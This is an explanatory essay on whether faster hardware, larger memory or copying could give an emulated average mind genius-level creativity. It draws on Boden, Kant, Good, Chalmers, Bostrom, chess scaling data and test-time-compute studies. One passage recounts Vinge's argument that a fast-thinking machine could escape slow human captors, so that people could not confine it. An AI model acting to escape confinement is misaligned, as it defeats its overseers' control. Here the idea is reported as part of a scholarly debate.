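# Can speed, memory or copying of artificial minds produce genius-level creativity?

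## What counts as genius, and what it means to amplify a mind

Unlike a human brain, a computer program can run on faster hardware, work with a larger memory, train for the equivalent of many human lifetimes, and exist in a million identical copies. Since the 1960s, statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have asked how much such advantages would improve a mind's abilities. One version of this question is whether they could give an ordinary mind the creative power of a genius. Genius-level creativity here means producing work so new and valuable that it changes what others in a field do, at a level very few people reach. Amplification means giving an existing mind more speed, memory, practice or copies without changing its basic design.

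Suppose a laboratory scans the brain of a programmer of average ability in enough detail to run it as software, and the copy thinks exactly as she does. If the laboratory can buy any hardware but can't edit the mind, could it make the copy a genius?

*Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, considers a similar case, using a program rather than a copied brain. The program has the abilities of an average human programmer, never gets bored, and runs a hundred times faster than a person for one year, so it can spend a hundred person-years on a single task. At a thousand lines of working code per day of human work, which is a very high rate, it would write about 36 million lines, close to the 45 million that Windows XP supposedly contained. Chiang calls this impressive but still far from writing an AI more intelligent than itself. That would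 take a major research breakthrough, and nobody can guarantee that an average programmer will have one, however long she works.

The conclusion is weaker than it may look, because a breakthrough that nobody can guarantee might still be likely, and Chiang doesn't estimate the odds. He also assumes a constant rate of output, which ignores anything the programmer might learn in a hundred years on the job. But his contrast between a great deal of competent work and one idea of the right sort is the right place to start.

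### New, valuable and surprising

Most psychologists call a product creative if it is both new and valuable. This definition is so widely accepted among them that it is called "the standard definition", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023). Novelty alone is not enough, since a random string of letters may be new without being valuable. The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, adds that a creative idea must also be surprising.

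Some philosophers reject the value condition. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too soon to be useful even for torture, and they hold that it may still be creative. Even if they are right, the example has little bearing on genius, because a device that is useless to everyone is unlikely to change a field.

"New" also has two senses. Boden separates psychological creativity, which produces an idea new to the person who has it, from historical creativity, which produces an idea nobody has had before. A twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve is creative only in the psychological sense. Fields change in response to historical creativity, but psychological creativity matters a good deal when judging what a mind can do. A program that worked out calculus today from what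 Newton knew, without having met it anywhere, would show remarkable powers even though it added nothing to mathematics.

Boden then distinguishes three ways of being creative. A thinker may combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as Niels Bohr did when he compared the atom to the solar system. A thinker may instead explore what Boden calls a conceptual space, a structured style of thought such as the sonnet, tonal harmony or an area of chemistry. The rules of such a space usually permit many ideas that nobody has yet had. Noughts and crosses is an exception, because its space, unlike that of chess, is so small that players have long since made every possible move. The deepest creativity transforms the space by changing its rules, so that people can have ideas the old rules excluded. Arnold Schoenberg dropped the rule that a piece must begin and end in the same key. Nikolai Lobachevsky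 and other mathematicians dropped Euclid's fifth axiom and arrived at non-Euclidean geometry.

Boden's examples suggest that better hardware could help with transformation as well as exploration, even though searching inside a space never leads out of it. Evolutionary programs make random changes to their own rules, and some of the resulting images look radically different from earlier ones. Boden thinks making such transformations is relatively easy, and the hard part is stating our aesthetic values clearly enough. In the two image-making programs she describes, a person picks the winners in each generation. Combination also requires judgement, because a computer can pair ideas endlessly but most pairs have no point. Judgement may therefore limit an amplified mind long before a shortage of new ideas does.

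### Kant's genius and the psychologists'

Plato had Socrates suggest that great poets compose in a kind of divine madness. Young (2021) writes in *Creativity* that natural explanations gradually replaced this view, and a genius came to mean a person capable of significant creativity. In 1790, Immanuel Kant already attributed genius to nature rather than to the Muses.

Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement*, defines genius as the inborn talent "which gives the rule to art". No one could have written the rule down beforehand, so originality is the first mark of genius. Because nonsense can also be original, Kant requires that the works be exemplary, meaning that other people must be able to take them as models and judge by them. He adds that geniuses do not know how their ideas came to them and cannot teach anyone to have similar ones. He also calls genius a rare phenomenon whose example gives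 rise to a school.

On Kant's account, Newton was not a genius, because he could explain to anyone every step from the elements of geometry to his greatest discoveries. Kant attributes whatever people can learn in that way to industry. The greatest scientific inventor therefore differs "only in degree" from the most hardworking apprentice, while Homer differs from both in kind. If so, speed and copies, which multiply industry, might in principle let the programmer reach Newton's physics but never Homer's verse.

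Kant's argument is weakest where it moves from learning a discovery to making one. Students can follow Newton's steps because Newton has already taken them, but this doesn't show that patient effort would have found those steps. Kant partly concedes this when he allows that the discovery took a great mind. Nor is he consistent about art. He also writes that genius supplies only rich material, and that giving it form requires academic training. *A New Look at Kant's Genius* treats the two accounts as incompatible. If the second is right, people can learn a good part of what makes a great poem through practice.

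Psychologists have a more public standard. James Kaufman and Ronald Beghetto proposed four levels of creativity in 2009, which *Creativity in AI* (Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, 2024) summarises. The lowest, "mini-c", covers a child's experiments with Lego, and "little-c" covers everyday improvisation, such as holding a vacuum cleaner to the ceiling to remove flies. "Pro-C" covers professionals who make new work without a historical contribution, and "Big-C" covers Darwin's theory of evolution, the printing press and the *Mona Lisa*. Genius in this sense means rare and lasting influence. This standard fits the question of amplification better than Kant's because it is open to scientists as well as painters. It also depends partly on society's judgement, which can come late. *Creativity in AI* gives Bach and Van Gogh as artists whose value the world recognised long after their deaths.

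Whether a machine would understand such works, or experience anything in producing them, is a separate question. Some philosophers hold that only agents can be creative, since nobody calls a unique and beautiful snowflake creative. Others object that a machine without consciousness cannot appreciate what it makes. Boden grants these objections for the sake of argument and asks whether computers could produce ideas that at least appear creative. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) similarly measures intelligence only by outputs, arguing that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. The debate about amplification is mostly about works judged as outputs in this way.

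### From the ultraintelligent machine to superintelligence

That debate goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good's machine is beyond genius by definition, so the argument is about what would follow from having one. He expected computers to gain perhaps a millionfold advantage over the brain in pulse rate, but thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would also have to be "ultraparallel".

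Chiang objects that the definition assumes too much. If intelligent beings could raise intelligence step by step, he argues, we should see this happening at lower levels, yet people with an IQ of 160 have never managed to bring someone from 70 to 100. He also compares self-improvement to a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run. A programmer writes a new compiler that produces faster programs, then uses it to compile itself. The compiler now runs faster too, but compiling it again yields only another copy, because all the ingenuity came from the programmer. Chiang admits that compilers are very different from AI programs, and a compiler cannot do research, so the comparison proves little about Good's machine. It is still a fair illustration of amplification, in which the same design runs faster.

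Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, used the term weak superhumanity in *Technological Singularity* (1993) for a mind that merely thinks fast. Strong superhumanity, he wrote, would take more than "cranking up the clock speed on a human-equivalent mind". He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind running at very high speed, but conceded that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like.

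Chalmers defines intelligence so that more speed, with no other relevant change, does not count as more intelligence. He points out that speed could even grow explosively on its own. Suppose that processors double in speed with every two years of design work, and that the designers are human-level programs running on the latest processors. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. If physics set no limit, the infinite series of doublings would take four years in total. The designers would end up thinking enormously fast, but they need not be any more intelligent than they were at the beginning.

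Chalmers also doubts that copying a brain leads beyond human intelligence, because past a certain point, emulating a brain more accurately does not make the system more intelligent. But he thinks emulation could help in other ways. Emulated brains running on fast hardware or in large clusters might find another route to greater intelligence sooner than people would, or engineers might modify the emulations. Modification goes beyond amplification because it changes the design. Running emulations faster or in clusters is still amplification, but the genius they produced might be a different machine.

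Many later writers use vocabulary from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing one. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to the definition that the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* entry takes from Bostrom. Faster hardware leads towards speed superintelligence, and copying leads towards collective superintelligence. Extra memory and practice are harder to classify, because either might change how a mind thinks as well as how much it gets done.

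Bostrom expects the boundaries between these forms to matter less in the long run. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his chapter, explains that the three forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks that each is especially good at, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually lead to the others. Whether this holds for the average programmer is disputed. If enough fast or parallel work of her quality could design a better mind, then hardware alone would be enough to produce one indirectly, but Chiang says there is no guarantee that she would make that breakthrough.

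### One scale or different kinds of mind

Talk of reaching genius suggests a scale, with the programmer somewhere in the middle and Newton near the top. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call this the linear model of intelligence and trace it through the writings of Ray Kurzweil and Bostrom. They discuss the ranking of minds in general and build on earlier criticism by the philosopher Susan Schneider.

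Chilson and Schwitzgebel's central objection to a single scale of intelligence is that the choice of weights would be arbitrary. Suppose someone listed every type of mental task, decided how much each should count, and combined a system's scores into one figure. One such model might give the system an intelligence of 3.56. Another model, about as plausible, would give a very different figure, and only taste could decide between the two. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer to think of intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Because a mind can be strong in some of the many possible goals and environments and hopeless in others, any single number leaves out most of the information. IQ tests don't solve this problem. Their scores may correlate with a wider set of abilities in humans, but that is a fact about one species. Artificial minds are likely to be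 "strange", combining superhuman performance with surprising errors, sometimes within the same domain.

The idea of a scale still has some support. Many researchers believe that a general factor, called *g*, underlies human performance on many different mental tasks, though Chalmers notes that Cosma Shalizi has argued it is a statistical artefact. Boden's view of creativity also suggests continuity. She grounds creativity in conceptual thinking, perception, memory and self-criticism, which everyone has, rather than in a special faculty confined to an elite. This does not settle the matter, because an unusual arrangement of ordinary abilities might achieve what having more of each would not.

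Chalmers's better defence gives up the single scale and keeps the argument. It needs two capacities:

- G, a capacity that amplifies itself, in the sense that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. Programming ability is a candidate.
- H, a capacity that people care about, which is correlated with G in such a way that a large enough increase in G always produces a certain small increase in H.

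If a capacity H rises with another capacity G, and people can build systems with more G than they have themselves, then both G and H will explode unless something intervenes. This argument doesn't require a definition of intelligence or a scale that ranks an octopus against a chess engine. If H is genius-level creativity, the dispute about scales becomes a factual question about whether creativity rises with the capacities that machines can increase. Chalmers does not assume that it does. He finds such a link more plausible at first sight for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy, and he warns that correlations among human abilities may not hold in artificial systems.

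Part of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection does not apply to the copied programmer. A copy that runs a hundred times faster can do whatever the original can do, and sooner, so we can rank the two without weighing one strength against another. Amplified versions of a single mind can therefore be roughly ordered by ability, but Newton may not fit anywhere in that order. If his mind differed from the programmer's only in how much it could do, enough hardware should bring her level with him, but if it worked differently, she could be amplified indefinitely without ever matching him.

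## What happens when the same mind thinks faster

Speed is the simplest advantage the laboratory could give the copied programmer, because it changes only how fast she thinks. Hardware allows for a large speedup. Digital components run about ten million times faster than neurons, according to *Superintelligence 5*, and can communicate about two million times faster.

### A thousand years in a working day

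Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes the best-known description of a very fast mind, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A brain emulation running ten thousand times faster than a biological brain could read a book in seconds and write a PhD thesis in half a day. At a million times the speed of a brain, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Eight hours at that speed equal just over 900 years, so the figure is about right if the emulation never rests.

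In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers argues that speed and numbers alone might produce something close to superintelligence, even if human thinking were already close to the best possible. He imagines a being that achieves in one second as much as the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. He thinks such a being would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs.

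To fit five years of thought into a second, a mind would have to run about 158 million times faster than a person. To do the work of 300 people one after another in that second, it would have to run about 47 billion times faster. But the example starts with geniuses, so it illustrates what speed adds to genius and leaves open whether speed could produce it. Bostrom's emulation might be an ordinary scholar, and it might write PhD theses for a thousand years without writing one that changes its field.

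A stronger argument for speed is that many ideas can only come after other ideas. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) says that the difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first is mostly time. Nobody could invent the transistor until someone had discovered electricity. He calls this resource "serial causal depth", meaning the number of events that can happen one after another, and hiring more people does little to increase it. *Superintelligence 5* gives a small-scale example, in which someone running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once might be only a bit quicker than one.

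A neuron fires about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most a hundred or so steps in a row, however many neurons take part. An ordinary 2013 processor could perform about 10^14 steps in a row in a day. Yudkowsky estimates that if people had held one continuous conversation for the last 150,000 years, with a remark every five seconds, it would contain only about 10^12 remarks. A fast enough mind could therefore follow chains of reasoning too long for a person to finish in a lifetime.

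Longer chains are more likely to contain a mistake, though, however fast they run. If each step has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a chain of a thousand steps comes out right only about 37 per cent of the time. The programmer could use her extra time to check the steps, but this helps only if she can recognise her own mistakes.

Speed might also earn her a reputation for genius by letting her make discoveries first. Boden's historical creativity belongs to whoever has an idea first, even if others would have had it soon afterwards. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* describes the discovery of DNA's structure as a race that anyone with the right tools and basic competence could have won within a few months. This is only one reader's opinion, but if even a few great discoveries fit the description, a competent scientist thinking a thousand times faster than her rivals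 could make all of them.

### The fast dog and the locked room

Vinge raised the classic objection to speed when he asked of a dog's mind running very fast, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He clearly expected the answer to be no. The computer scientist Hutter points out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and that dogs' advantage over worms is not merely speed.

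Vinge thought speed had some use. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by captors who think a million times more slowly. Given what felt like years, a prisoner could surely find a way out. He used the example to argue that people couldn't confine even a "weakly superhuman" machine. But escaping slow captors takes only ordinary cunning and a lot of time, and it isn't obvious that those are enough to produce a great theorem or poem.

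The dog example shows that speed cannot close every gap between minds. Whether it can close the gap between an average programmer and a genius is a separate question, because the programmer can read, write, calculate and learn calculus from a textbook, none of which a dog can do at all. She may already have every kind of ability that Newton had, to a lesser degree.

This makes Chiang's average programmer a better test. In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, he compares the program's hundred years of work to locking a person in a room. He doubts that this is a good way to get major breakthroughs, because an isolated person may have one great idea but is unlikely to have several. James Watson and Francis Crick both worked for decades after describing the structure of DNA in 1953, but other people invented DNA sequencing and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA.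 Chiang concludes that AI versions of the two, running at a hundred times normal speed, would probably have achieved less than the world's molecular biologists did.

The careers of Watson and Crick are weak evidence for this. Other people made the later discoveries during the same decades, so nobody knows what the pair would have found if they had worked in the field alone for several centuries. But Chiang is right that a fast mind would have to wait for its slower colleagues. If the programmer thinks a hundred times faster than normal, a year of other scientists' papers reaches her over what feels like a century.

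### Twenty poodles and a universal computer

In *Genius dogs*, a message to an internet discussion list, Bostrom (1997) asked whether a human brain or a dog's brain would become a superintelligence if it were simply sped up enough. He answered yes to both, with one condition.

The argument relies on the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape by following a short list of simple rules. It can imitate any other computer whose program is on the tape. A person of normal intelligence could do the same with enough scrap paper, time and patience, since she would only have to look up a rule, write a symbol and move to the next square. According to Church's thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything that a mechanical process can compute. Bostrom assumes that this includes whatever a brain or a finite superintelligence does, and he sets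 aside the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that brains do something no computer can. So the person, if she were fast enough and followed the right program, could produce everything a superintelligence could.

Bostrom describes how uploaded dogs could also run a genius-level mind. Twenty poodles first learn, over a few months, to carry out the basic operations of a Turing machine. Coloured lights show them the input, and they give the output by pushing with a paw. Their brains are then uploaded to an enormous computer, where the dogs run back and forth along a virtual tape with the instructions written on one side. The scheme needs twenty dogs because a bored dog starts to make mistakes, but the dogs are unlikely to all get bored at once. The majority's answer counts as the output, and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. Together, the dogs run a "universal intelligence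 algorithm" or simulate the brain of a human genius.

This recipe could work in principle, but only if somebody supplies the program. To simulate a human genius, the laboratory must already have one to scan. To run a universal intelligence algorithm, it must already have solved the problem of designing a very intelligent mind. In either case, the poodles only run the program. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about people who cannot understand linear algebra. If they were immortal and never bored, they could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand on a long enough paper tape, but they still wouldn't understand linear algebra, because the concepts would be on the tape and not in their brains.

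Being able to compute anything computable is therefore a very weak qualification for genius. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord had argued from the theory of computation that ordinary machines could never design superintelligent ones. Chalmers replies that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same computational class, yet they differ enormously in intelligence.

Simulating a genius by hand would also be extremely slow. Hutter cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second. At the lower figure, a person who carried out one operation per second would need about 32 million years to simulate one second of the genius's thought. If she were sped up a millionfold, she would still need about 32 years. She would achieve much more by using the same speed to think in her own way.

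Bostrom guessed that the algorithm might be simple enough for a person to memorise, perhaps a few features of a neural network and a simple learning rule such as backpropagation. This guess has held up fairly well, because today's language models do learn by backpropagation. But training them means adjusting billions of numerical parameters using vast amounts of text, and the dogs would have to carry out all of that training as well.

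### What blind search costs

If nobody gives the programmer the right program, or the right idea, she has to find it. The worst way is to try every possibility. An idea that takes *n* yes-or-no choices to write down is one of 2^*n* possible strings of *n* bits. Someone with no clue which strings are promising may need up to 2^*n* trials, and will need about half that on average.

Suppose the programmer has time for *T* trials. She can then be sure of finding any idea up to log₂ *T* bits long. If she runs *k* times faster, the limit becomes

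log₂(*kT*) = log₂ *T* + log₂ *k*.

A million is about 2^20, so a mind that runs a million times faster can search all strings only about 20 bits longer than before, whatever length it could reach originally. That is about four letters of ordinary text. If it could try every ten-letter string in a year, it could now try every fourteen-letter string in the same time. Even the 158-million-fold speed-up in the Manhattan Project example would add only about 27 bits.

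If most thinking were like this, the result would be what Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle". The return on an amount of thought *w* would grow only as log(*w*), and millions of von Neumanns would accomplish only slightly more than one. He contrasts this with a scenario based on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, although each brought large practical gains. He admits that this is "incredibly oversimplified", but it is a reason to doubt that useful improvements in thinking always become exponentially harder to find.

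People search with some guidance, and even a little saves an enormous amount of work. Trying every setting of a lock with a 40-bit combination could take about 1.1 trillion trials. If the lock clicks whenever the next ten bits are correct, the search splits into four, each taking at most 1,024 trials. That makes 4,096 in total, about 270 million times fewer. In research, the click might be a partial result that looks right, an experiment that partly works or a sense that one approach is more elegant than another.

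How much speed helps also depends on how well a mind judges which options to try. If its judgement narrows each step to *b* options, looking *d* steps ahead takes about *b*^*d* trials, and a *k*-fold speed-up adds log *k* / log *b* steps. A mind that becomes a million times faster can therefore look six steps further ahead if it tries ten options per step, twenty if it tries two, and about 145 if its judgement is good enough to average only 1.1. The same hardware would do much more for a mind with excellent judgement than for an average one, and the programmer's judgement is average. Speed alone would not improve that judgement, though practice might, as it does for programs that play against themselves.

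### Faster or smarter

Hutter asks whether a speed-up should count as an increase in intelligence. If a mind and its surroundings sped up equally, the mind wouldn't notice any difference. If only the mind speeds up, it can think longer about each observation, which should lead to better decisions. But it also gets less new information for each hour it experiences, and Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with a fixed amount of information.

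Much of the effect of faster thinking depends on how the mind uses the extra computing. Many AI programs use anytime algorithms, which give better answers the longer they run. On simple, well-defined problems, such as search and planning, some of them reach the best possible answer with unlimited computing. Hutter writes that on realistic problems that involve learning, they usually stop improving before they reach the best possible answer. He concludes that no clear line separates speed from intelligence.

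In his reply, Chalmers agrees that the line is hard to draw, and says that the instant Manhattan Project illustrates why. But he thinks we can distinguish faster hardware from better algorithms reasonably well, and then decide which improvements to call gains in intelligence. This seems right, and the decision matters less for genius, because other people judge genius by the work. Speed won't give the programmer an important proof she would never have found, but if she would eventually have found it on her own, speed could let her find it centuries sooner, and her colleagues will hardly care whether this makes her more intelligent.

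### What chess programs gained from speed

Chess provides the longest record of how much extra computing improves performance. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Over that time, the computing the programs used grew about 100-million-fold, and their play went from novice to superhuman. Each tenfold increase in computing went with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. A player with a 242-point advantage can expect to score about 80 per cent in a match. In Go, each tenfold increase went with a gain of 246 points.

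Thompson and colleagues explain why progress takes so much computing. If each player has ten possible moves at each turn, looking four moves ahead means judging 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means judging a million. Computing power therefore has to grow exponentially for playing strength to grow linearly.

However, at this rate a millionfold speed-up, which is six tenfold steps, would add about 1,450 points. That would lift a program from 1,500, the level of an ordinary club player, to above the 2,882 that Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014, the highest rating any human had achieved. If every field worked like chess, the programmer would have an excellent chance of succeeding.

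This extrapolation has two problems. First, chess programs became better designed during the same decades, so some of the gain that appears to come from hardware may come from better methods. Thompson and colleagues find that differences in computing explain 88 per cent of the differences in performance, but they also cite a study estimating that a modern chess program on a 100-megahertz personal computer of 1994 would have reached the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat Kasparov later in the 1990s, examined 200 million positions a second, so a better program could apparently do the same job with a tiny fraction of the hardware.

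The other problem is that chess has exact rules, and everyone can tell who has won. A program that looks further ahead will eventually reach positions where the result is certain, but a composer or a biologist has no such guarantee.

### Language models that think for longer

Modern language models allow a closer comparison because researchers can give the same trained model more or less time to think. A reasoning model writes out its working as text before answering a question, and researchers measure the length of this text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Longer reasoning is one form of test-time compute, the computing a model uses while it works on a problem. It lets the model take more steps in a row before answering, just as faster hardware would let the programmer take more steps before the deadline.

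Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, tested two open models on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. If a model tried to finish early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue, and when it reached its token limit, they made it answer. With 2,000 tokens, the better model, R1-32B, solved 37.8 per cent of the problems. Doubling the limit to 4,000 tokens added 8.7 percentage points, doubling it again to 8,000 added 7.3, and doubling it to 16,000 added only 1.1. The highest score was 55.8 per cent, at 12,000 tokens.

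After that the score fell by 0.9 points, which is about half a problem out of 60, so the levelling off is more convincing than the decline. Zhou and colleagues also report that between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, answers changed from right to wrong 61 times and from wrong to right 43 times. On 60 problems this should have lowered the score by about 30 points, but by their own figures it rose slightly, so the counts are hard to trust. Individual cases are clearer. In one combinatorics problem, the model reached the correct answer, 220, then decided it had counted some cases twice and changed the answer to 198.

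*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 survey, reports a similar pattern, in which accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning, peaks and then falls. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that shorter answers are more accurate on average than longer ones. Part of that difference may arise because models write more on hard problems, so it doesn't prove that the extra length caused the errors.

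In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at what happens after a model reaches a correct answer. They took models that reason about pictures and diagrams, interrupted them after each step, and made them answer immediately. Many of the models had the correct answer very early, sometimes before writing any reasoning, and some later abandoned it. If the models had stopped at their first correct answer, accuracy would have risen by nearly 10 per cent on average.

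No model could follow this rule, because it requires the answer key. The measure is also generous, since a model that switches between guesses gets credit if any of them is right. Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guesses should be most common in multiple-choice questions, whereas models lost a correct answer about twice as often when they had to write their own answers. This reply is reasonable but doesn't entirely remove the problem. In any case, the models often produced the right answer but could not identify it as right.

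On some tasks, models become less accurate when they reason for longer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts such as "you have an apple and an orange", added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time when it reasoned little or not at all, but only 85 to 90 per cent of the time when it reasoned at length. When the distraction was computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80 per cent. OpenAI's o3 behaved differently, and with the code it did better when it reasoned for longer.

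Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, and they say that longer reasoning generally improves performance. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. When the models failed, their written reasoning shows that they noticed the simple answer, then went back to the irrelevant details and tried to use every piece of information in the question.

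Training can change this. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes models that answer questions about sound. Without special training, longer reasoning made their performance collapse. After training that rewarded good reasoning steps as well as right answers, performance rose steadily with length, to a peak of 76.5 per cent. The best version, which also had a penalty for overthinking, reached 77.1 per cent using only 35 to 40 tokens. This is very short reasoning, so the result may not carry over to long proofs, but it suggests that the point at which longer reasoning stops helping depends on the model's training. The peak at 12,000 tokens applies to R1-32B, and a mind with better judgement could use far more time.

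### Waiting for the world

Even perfect judgement would not provide information that nobody has collected. In the passage that Milan quotes, Bostrom imagines a mind running at ten thousand times normal speed, to which a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the floor. A bacterial culture or a clinical trial would seem to take even longer.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the mistaken belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, he argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading all the existing scientific literature and thinking about it, because the data needed do not yet exist. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. Even the cleverest physicists need colliders. Computer simulations can run faster than nature, but scientists still have to test them against real cells and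 atoms, which change only at their natural speed.

This objection also applies to the instant Manhattan Project. The wartime scientists had to separate uranium, build reactors and test a bomb, and none of that could have happened in a second. Kelly's other examples have held up less well. He mocked the idea that an AI might quickly work out how proteins fold, but AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, has since won its creators a Nobel Prize. Even so, AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Its success is evidence that existing data can contain far more information than people have extracted from them, but also that someone has to collect the data first.

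In a shorter essay, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly adds that the best theories and experiments do not always come from the most intelligent people. Sometimes they come from people who keep repeating an experiment until it works. He means this as an argument against relying on intelligence, but it slightly favours the programmer, since a copy that never gets tired or bored could be extremely persistent.

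Faster thinking would speed up some fields much more than others. Yudkowsky contrasts theoretical mathematics, where progress depends almost entirely on thought, with astronomy, where researchers who thought twice as fast would still be short of telescope time. He suggests telling the two kinds of field apart by whether their instruments sit idle. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on theirs, but most laboratories close at night so that people can sleep, which they wouldn't do if instruments were the bottleneck. The test is clever, but a laboratory might be idle because it lacks people to run the experiments, not because it lacks ideas.

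In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses an idea from economics to try to estimate the effect on science as a whole. Extra intelligence may add little when something else is scarce, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He lists five things that could limit the benefit of more intelligence: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic for anyone to predict, constraints such as laws and people's habits, and the laws of physics. He argues that, over time, intelligence can find ways around many of these limits, for example by inventing an experiment on cells that replaces a slower one on animals.

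Amodei is especially optimistic about biology. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. One of his reasons is that many of these discoveries could have come much sooner. Scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He also observes that a very small number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests skill rather than luck.

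This evidence supports Amodei's view that laboratories are not the only bottleneck, but it doesn't show that speed would help an average mind. The AI he has in mind is already more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner, and 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Thousands of competent biologists had 25 years to think of using CRISPR, and if the same few people keep making the great discoveries, their ability seems to be scarcer than time.

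A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, makes the cost of waiting precise. Suppose that a share *w* of a project consists of waiting for experiments, and that the rest is thinking. If the thinking becomes *k* times faster and the waiting stays the same, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*).

A ten-year project might include one year of waiting, so that *w* is 0.1. If the scientist thinks ten times faster, the nine years of thinking shrink to just under eleven months, and the project takes 1.9 years. At a hundred times normal speed it takes a year and 33 days, and at a million times, a year and five minutes. Faster thinking can never make the project more than ten times faster, because the year of waiting remains. The table gives the overall speed-up for other shares of waiting.

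| Share of the project spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| None | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The formula assumes that the waiting time is fixed, but it often isn't. A scientist with more time to think might design one decisive experiment where others would have run five, or run all five at once. The formula also covers only one project. A fast mind could work on hundreds, switching to another whenever one had to wait, so its total output could grow much more than the table shows, as long as there were enough laboratories. Amodei's tenfold increase could therefore be possible even in a field where every experiment takes months. He thinks most major discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, so scientists could pursue many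 at the same time.

If the programmer had only one project and ran at a million times normal speed, she would wait what felt like about 19,000 years for a cell culture that takes a week. The laboratory could pause her until the results arrived, but then she would get no extra thinking done. If she kept thinking, she would need somewhere to store what she worked out. Vinge expected that after a few thousand years, a mind whose capacity never grew would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person.

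## What a larger memory adds

The laboratory could delay Vinge's tape loop by giving the programmer more memory, but "memory" can mean either a store or a workspace. The store is everything a mind knows and can recall. The workspace, which psychologists call working memory, holds the ideas a mind can bring together and compare at one time. A chess player keeps the openings she has learned in her store and follows a line of play in her workspace.

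A larger memory gives a mind more facts to combine. Someone who knows *n* facts can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of facts roughly quadruples the number of pairs. A million facts make about 500 billion pairs, and the programmer would need nearly 16,000 years to consider each for one second. If one pair in a billion contained a useful idea, she could find about 500 ideas. With a hundred million facts, she could find about five million. But in both cases she would have to go through a billion pairs, on average, for each idea. So a larger memory lets her make more discoveries in total, but she won't make them any faster unless the new facts produce useful pairs more often or she can tell which pairs to try.

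A larger workspace helps with ideas that depend on several facts at once. A mind that can hold seven items at a time can compare 35 groups of three, while one that can hold 70 can compare 54,740.

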